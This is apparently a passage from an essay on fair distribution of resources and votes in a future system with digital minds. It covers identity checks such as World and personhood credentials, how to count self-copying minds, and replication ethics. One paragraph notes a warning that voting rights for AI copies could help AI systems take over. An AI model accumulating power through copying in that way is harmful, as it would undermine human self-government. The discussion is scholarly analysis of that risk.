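Alternatively, the system could make it hard to register under false names by requiring proof of personhood, in which someone shows that she is a real person who hasn't registered before, ideally without revealing who she is. The system could then give each person a claim of 1, so that nine people together outweigh one, without giving anyone a reason to open nine accounts.

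An identity check that only makes cheating expensive may not prevent it. Suppose a system divides resources worth $1 billion equally among accounts, and a million honest users have one account each, worth about $1,000. A cheat who can get accounts for $10 each profits most by getting nine million. He spends $90 million, receives $900 million, and leaves each honest user with $100. At $250 per account, he would still get a million accounts and half of the resources. Cheating stops being profitable only when an account costs as much as an honest user's full share. An AI system therefore needs stronger identity checks when it controls more valuable resources.

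The best-known attempt at a global check is World, formerly Worldcoin, co-founded by Sam Altman. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and issues a credential to anyone whose iris it hasn't scanned before. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority forbade it to pay people for scans. In May, World opened in the United States, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya. Government digital identity wallets are another possible basis for a check. European Union law requires member states to offer them to residents by the end of 2026, but they exist mainly to show someone's identity or age, and a person with ties to two states might be able to get two.

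In 2024, researchers led by Steven Adler proposed "personhood credentials" that would let people prove to a website that they are human without letting it track them elsewhere. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential. A person could still collect credentials from several issuers, so the method limits how many names one person can use, but not always to one. A single issuer would avoid this, but it could then exclude people from the list of users or add invented ones.

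Even a perfect check that each account belongs to a different person can't stop someone from buying or renting other people's credentials. This does limited harm when users want resources for themselves, because someone who sells her share at a fair price gets something in return. It matters more for decisions about a common future. One vote among a million has little effect on whether a galaxy stays wild, so someone who cares about the wilderness might still sell hers for a few dollars. If enough people sell, the buyer decides the outcome, as he would have by voting under false names.

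A check also can't measure how independent people's opinions are. Nine people may support the wilderness because each thought about it, because one of them persuaded the rest, or because an employer told them to. Counting them as nine is reasonable in the first two cases and doubtful in the third, but their credentials would look the same in all three. Iris scans identify human bodies and government records identify citizens, so neither could be used to decide how to count a digital copy of someone the system has already registered.

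## Digital minds that can copy themselves

If Clara opens a second account under a false name, only one person benefits. But if she is a mind that runs on a computer and she copies herself, there may be two people with separate experiences and plans, and a system that treats the copy as a fake could leave one of them with nothing.

Digital minds could be AI systems or emulations (programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain). *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) calls them "largely hypothetical" for now. Future systems might have claims on others even if they feel nothing. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) apply the philosopher John Rawls's standard for equal citizenship, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of what makes life good. They argue that an AI system could have both without being conscious, though they don't think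 any current system has both.

Excluding such minds could therefore be unjust. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with a mind much like a human adult's. She must live under laws and economic rules but can't vote, own property or sign contracts, although she seems to have the same interest in political participation as anyone else. Yet Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply giving artificial persons the rights that humans have, partly because they could split into any number of duplicates and merge again. Giving Emma one vote seems fair, but if each duplicate also had a vote, she could decide elections by making a million copies of herself.

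### Equal votes and equal incomes

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) examines how the rapid copying of digital minds would affect institutions that treat everyone equally. A copied mind is an adult immediately, provided there is hardware to run it, whereas a human needs nine months of gestation and many years to grow up. Population changes that would take humans centuries could therefore happen within a small part of one lifetime.

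Suppose a fund of $20 billion a year pays equal incomes to a million humans and 1,000 digital minds. Each gets almost $20,000. If the digital minds double every month, they outnumber the humans after ten months, and the income has fallen to about $9,900. After 20 months there are more than a billion of them, and everyone gets $19. The digital minds also have a majority of the votes from the tenth month on, so they could rewrite the rules on taxes and property.

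Humans might need the income more than ever, because competition among copies could push wages down to the cost of running a copy. But the copies could have strong claims too. Their owners might delete them whenever a better version appeared. Shulman and Bostrom think a mind could be entitled to extra resources if it dies young when it could have lived for a long time.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for Arb Research, replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal incomes. Many countries pay disability benefits only to disabled people, and few citizens find this unfair, since disabled people have greater needs. Humans could likewise get more than digital minds that need less money to live. This is a good point about fairness, but paying digital minds less only delays the problem. If each human gets $15,000 and each digital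 mind needs $10, the fund can support 500 million digital minds, and in the example there are more than that after 19 months.

A system that wants to keep paying humans enough to live on therefore has to limit either copying or what copies receive. Shulman and Bostrom defend such limits with a thought experiment in which humans can produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would then probably require parents to post a bond covering the child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. If humans could duplicate themselves, constitutions might require them to share their votes with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if we would accept these restrictions on humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

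In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively generalize this, arguing that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or change the principle of one person, one vote. They also argue that a universal safety net requires limits on reproduction even in the short run. They propose that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence, but they don't think equal status always requires equal rights. A society might give copies from illegal mass replication less political power than similar minds, so that nobody gains by making them.

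*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says there is a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could help AI systems take over by increasing their legitimate power. Giving copies the right to vote seems especially risky for this reason.

### A ten-thousandth for humans

Shulman and Bostrom also consider "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that get far more well-being out of the same resources than humans do. Such minds might cost little to run, think thousands of times faster and never tire of their pleasures. There are then three policies to compare:

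- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would consider the compromise about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might find it more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, a 0.01 percent share would be 100 times today's entire economy. People who don't yet know which side will have power, or which moral theory is right, therefore have a reason to support the compromise.

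The post for Arb Research objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain the 90 percent. They presumably assume that more resources hardly help people who are already very rich. But Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might discover expensive new ways to live even better. Someone whose utility is the square root of her resources would get only 1 percent as much utility from a ten-thousandth of all resources as from all of them, while someone with modest wishes could get just as much. Both the bargain and Kosoy's hope that private worlds would satisfy nearly everyone therefore depend on whether most people's wishes have a limit.

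The post also argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse numbers with efficiency. If there are many more digital minds than humans, most well-being will probably be theirs, but this doesn't show that they use resources more efficiently. A million copies who each gain as much from a unit of resources as a human does would have a million claims to resources, but moving a unit from a human to a copy wouldn't raise total well-being. The argument for the 99.99 percent therefore depends on the other advantages of digital minds. One of these is that keeping a digital mind alive takes few resources, but according to the post, the paper gives little evidence for this.

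Humans would also need the bargain to last after digital minds outnumbered them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the bargain. This seems manipulative, but they point out that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. That is a reasonable defence of designing minds to be cooperative, but their consent would then be weak evidence that the bargain is fair. Bostrom and Shulman later acknowledged that informed consent might not protect AI systems if someone engineered the consent, or if an unusually compliant mind copied itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

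Their later paper also suggests three minimum levels for humans, and considers the case for each weaker than for the one before:

- Everyone gets at least a fantastically good life.
- Everyone gets at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe.
- Existing humanity as a whole controls a significant fraction, such as 10 percent, and distributes it broadly.

For eight billion people, a quadrillionth each adds up to 0.0008 percent, less than a tenth of what humans get in the original bargain. Ten percent would be a thousand times what they get in that bargain. So even if everyone agrees that both sides should do well, there is still much to negotiate. Bostrom and Shulman also find it very plausible that the dead should get some consideration, such as more than 1 percent of humanity's allocation, because people can still carry out their wishes.

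### Three ways to count a million copies

A bargain between humans and digital minds doesn't settle how much each copy gets. Suppose Clara is one of a million users, who each have one unit of resources, and she wants to make a million copies of herself. There would then be two million minds. Clara's lineage, which consists of her and all the copies descended from her, would have 1,000,001 members. The system could follow one of three rules:

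- **Equal shares per mind.** Every living mind gets the same amount.
- **A fixed share per lineage.** Clara and her copies divide the one unit she had.
- **Endowed copies.** Clara may make a copy only if she gives it a minimum amount of her own resources, say a thousandth of a unit.

| Rule | Members of Clara's lineage | Units for the lineage | Units for each member | Units for each other user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
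| Before copying | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares per mind | 1,000,001 | 500,000.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed share per lineage | 1,000,001 | 1 | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Endowed copies | 1,000 at most | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |

Equal shares per mind favour whoever makes the most copies of themselves. Suppose a million users, including Clara, have one unit each, and Clara makes a million copies of herself. Every user's share falls to half a unit, and Clara and her copies can outvote the other users by 1,000,001 to 999,999. Since Clara's own share also halves, she has a reason to copy herself only if she cares about her copies or a goal they share, or if the copies own their shares and can merge back into her, which would leave her with about half of everything.

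If the system gave resources only to minds running at the time of each distribution, Clara could start her copies just beforehand and stop them afterwards. The system could prevent this by requiring copies to exist for some minimum time. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view of personhood supports such a requirement. They think a language model running for a few minutes could perhaps have feelings but is much less clearly a person, because a person exercises a sense of justice and pursues a conception of the good over a whole life.

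Equal shares also give other users a reason to copy themselves. If everyone else doubled their numbers every month for 20 months, a user who refused would keep only about a millionth of her original share. Later generations would have equal shares, but those shares would shrink until nobody had enough to make more copies.

The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar effect in *Em Redistribution*, which is about a future economy of brain emulations. He expects a few very successful humans to produce huge clans of copies, each earning barely enough to keep running. Most other humans would make only a few copies and leave them well off. Transfers from rich individuals to poor ones would then move resources from the descendants of less successful humans to those of more successful ones. He adds that societies almost never take from families with many descendants to help families with few,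 so he doesn't expect much redistribution between clans.

### The citizen unit

Giving each lineage a fixed share would make lineages equal instead. In one proposal, a "citizen unit" can contain one individual or a billion descended from the same original. Each unit has the same number of votes, a basic income that might be a constant fraction of the economy, and protection from outside interference. Its members decide how to organize themselves. They can add a copy if it earns enough to pay its costs or if they are willing to live on less.

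Clara then can't take anything from other users by copying herself, because her copies share her original claim. The more copies she makes, the less each one gets. Suppose one lineage in a thousand makes a million copies and the rest make none. Each lineage still gets one unit, but 99.9 percent of all minds have to live on a millionth of a unit each.

One defence of this result is that each copy, unlike a child, who never agreed to be born, remembers deciding to copy herself and knew how little she would get. But this defence weakens as the copies change, and it fails if Clara edited their memories or preferences.

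A bigger problem is deciding when a copy has become someone else. A unit that ran out of money would have to delete some members, or perhaps merge their memories into similar copies. A critic of the proposal pointed out that copies can range from exact duplicates to individuals more like children, who inherit only a few traits. Families can't kill their children to save money, so at some point a member must gain the right to live and to leave.

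In response, the proposer suggested protecting members from abuse and letting a limited number leave each year to start new units, with the number depending on economic growth. If too many applied, some could stay in their old unit or pause their minds until there was room. But if the economy grew by 3 percent a year and only Clara's copies applied, all million could leave within 24 years and would then hold half of all units and votes. An annual limit therefore only delays the outcome that equal shares per mind would produce, unless each lineage also has a limit.

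Giving shares to lineages also requires a rule for ordinary children, who have two parents. If each child starts a new lineage with a full share, people can still gain influence by having descendants, though far more slowly than by copying. Bostrom and Shulman think this difference in speed may justify different reproduction rules for digital and biological minds.

### Paying for each copy

Shulman and Bostrom's idea of a bond for new minds is an example of the third rule. Clara has one unit, so she can make 999 copies, which leaves everyone in her lineage with a thousandth of a unit. To make a million copies, she would need about 1,000 units and would have to earn the rest from people willing to trade. If the minimum were a full unit, even one copy would take everything she had.

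This rule keeps new minds out of extreme poverty and spares other users from having to support them. But the protection lasts only if the endowment covers a copy's needs for her whole life. The rule also favours rich users, who can afford far more descendants than poor users can.

The endowment rule also doesn't protect elections. If each endowed copy had a full vote, someone could create enough copies to outvote a million users with about 1,000 units, a thousandth of all resources. The rule therefore works better if creators also have to share their votes with their copies, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest.

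If Clara's lineage doubled ten times, to 1,024 members, while nobody else made copies, the three rules would give its members very different shares. Under equal shares per mind, each member would still have 0.999 units, because the reduction would be spread over a million users. Under a fixed share per lineage, each would have slightly less than a thousandth of a unit. The endowment rule would forbid the tenth doubling, so the lineage would stop at 512 members with about two thousandths of a unit each. If all users' lineages doubled ten times, however, equal shares per mind would leave Clara's descendants no better off than a fixed share per lineage.

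Users could also run their minds faster instead of copying them. A digital mind running at a thousand times human speed experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom think that this subjective time is the right measure of how much a mind gains from a longer life. But if the system based shares on subjective time, users could get more by speeding up, just as they could get more by copying themselves if it based shares on the number of minds. A fixed share per lineage avoids both problems, because the lineage's members must use that share for any extra speed or copies.

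### Copies that turn into someone else

The system can apply a rule about lineages only if it knows whose copy each mind is. In a discussion with Kosoy about private worlds, Joe Collman raised several cases where this is unclear. In one, a user, say Hugo, makes ten billion copies of himself, and all of them later turn themselves into Ruth, whom he wants to suffer. Each copy begins as Hugo and agrees to the change, perhaps because he has lived as long as he wants to and thinks Ruth deserves it.

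With eight billion users and equal shares per mind, Hugo's copies would get more than half of all resources. A fixed share per lineage would limit how much he could spend on his plan without forbidding it. The system would also have to define lineages by descent instead of resemblance. Otherwise, the ten billion new minds that resemble Ruth would count as part of her lineage and reduce her share to almost nothing.

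Collman's other main case exposes a gap in Kosoy's two-stage bargaining procedure. In the first stage, users imagine that everyone else's experiences are ideal. This works only if the system can separate one user's experiences from another's. Suppose Hugo wants to experience Ruth's suffering in every detail. His experience might then have to contain an exact simulation of Ruth, who would suffer too.

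If the simulation counts only as part of Hugo's experience, the first stage can grant his wish, and the simulated Ruth's suffering becomes part of the fallback for the second stage. The real Ruth may be horrified, but she can stop it only by offering Hugo something he prefers. If the simulation counts as Ruth herself, Hugo imagines her suffering, but the system gives her what she wants and he has to experience her happiness. In Collman's version, someone who hopes to experience Hitler suffering instead experiences Hitler's wildest fantasies coming true.

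Kosoy's proposal forbids users from simulating other existing people without their consent, but Collman thought it would be hard to draw a principled line. A person's experiences may already consist of the experiences of smaller parts of the mind, and today's users may one day be parts of larger minds. If Ruth and Hugo merge, the system could give the new mind both their claims, so that neither gains nor loses resources by merging. But the system would still have to decide what to do if the new mind wants something that Ruth would have hated.

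Kosoy replied that only the original users count. On this view, Hugo remains one user whatever he turns into, and neither his copies nor the parts of his mind have claims of their own. This settles how to count them, but the copies' welfare then depends on the original users' goodwill. That goodwill would have no effect in the first stage if the suffering took place within Hugo's own experience.

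For such cases, Kosoy hoped to change the first stage so that other users' minds are "out of scope". The change would use infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory about which computations the physical world is running. When the system judged how well an outcome served Hugo, it would disregard whether anything was running Ruth's mind and what that mind was computing. It could then interpret nearly anything Hugo observed as a simulation of her suffering, so his wish would count as satisfied in the first stage without anyone simulating her.

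Kosoy was cautiously optimistic about this idea but conceded that it was unclear whether it would work. She said the theory's monotonicity principle, which is unrelated to the bargaining axioms of that name, creates bigger problems than the ones Collman had raised. Roughly, the principle prevents an agent from preferring that a computation not run, which makes it hard to represent even Ruth's wish that nobody simulate her in pain. Kosoy thought some variant of the theory might avoid this.

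Collman also suspected that Hugo could get around the restriction by describing his wish indirectly. Hugo might ask for an experience that comes with strong evidence that the real Ruth is suffering, without referring to the program that makes up her mind. If the system blocked such descriptions, it might also stop users from asking for many good things that involve each other. Collman noted that this would be a problem only in the first stage, because the second stage uses everyone's real preferences.

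### Whether identical lives count separately

The harm Hugo does might depend on whether ten billion identical lives are worse than one. Bostrom and Shulman think running a program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. In *Replication Ethics* (2019), Kent is much less sure that repeating a life makes the world better.

Kent imagines a group of 21-year-olds who are about to die of a disease that has left their brains intact. We can scan their brains and let them live on as emulations, isolated from the outside world and from each other. We could either run the same good life of one person many times or run equally good lives of many different people. The repeated runs use the same random numbers, so they are exactly alike. Repeating one person's life would probably be cheaper because it takes only one scan, so if the value of lives simply adds up, we should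 choose the repetitions.

Kent finds that hard to accept and describes two alternatives. One, "replication futility", holds that repeating a life adds nothing. Someone could hold this view because the universe already contains that life, or because there is only one experience however many computers produce it. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of computers may not matter. That number may also be unclear, since one could split every wire in a computer lengthwise and call the result two computers.

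According to "replication inferiority", each repetition is worth something, but less than a new person's life. Suppose a life is worth 1. A million identical runs are then worth a million if each counts in full, 1 under replication futility, and something in between under replication inferiority. For instance, if the second run were worth a half, the third a third, and so on, the total would be about 14.

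The usual reason for such diminishing returns doesn't apply. People get tired of oranges, but an emulation can't get tired of repeating her life because she doesn't remember the other runs. Kent still considers a universe with a billion different people better than one with a billion identical ones. He also suggests that it may be unjust to give one person many lives when others could have had one each. That objection is about who gets the benefit, so it could be correct even if every repetition were worth as much as the original.

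Kent draws support from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that destroys a person and creates two duplicates. Parfit thought this would be about as good for the person as ordinary survival, even though the duplicates would together have twice as many years to live. Kent takes this as a sign that Parfit leaned towards replication futility. The evidence is weak, since Parfit was mainly arguing that duplication isn't like death and never explained why the extra years matter so little.

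These doubts rarely apply to copies who want a share of resources. Clara's copies would live in the same world, find different jobs and friends, and soon stop being identical. Kent's question matters more for how owners use their resources, for example if one fills a galaxy with repetitions of one happy life. It also matters for Hugo's ten billion suffering Ruths. If replication futility also applied to suffering, running them all identically would be no worse than running one. Kent discusses only lives worth living, and people who accept the view for happy lives may well reject it for miserable ones.

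Small differences between lives don't avoid the problem. If one emulation's life differs from another's only because she briefly sees a slightly different shade of red, it can hardly be worth much more than an exact repetition. Kent worries about an AI system that tries to create as many valuable lives as possible. If its designers told it only that identical lives don't count separately, it would produce trivial variations of whichever life was easiest to run. The designers would also have to tell it how to measure the similarity of two lives and how much to discount similar ones.

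Such a measure could be dangerous for ordinary people, because someone might use it to argue that the members of a disfavoured group are all alike and count for less. Kent suggests that any sensible measure would treat every two people alive today as completely different, but he doesn't know how to define one and thinks nobody else has a fully satisfactory answer either. A system that gave similar users smaller shares would carry the same danger. It would also give Clara a reason to add a few easily added quirks to each of her copies.
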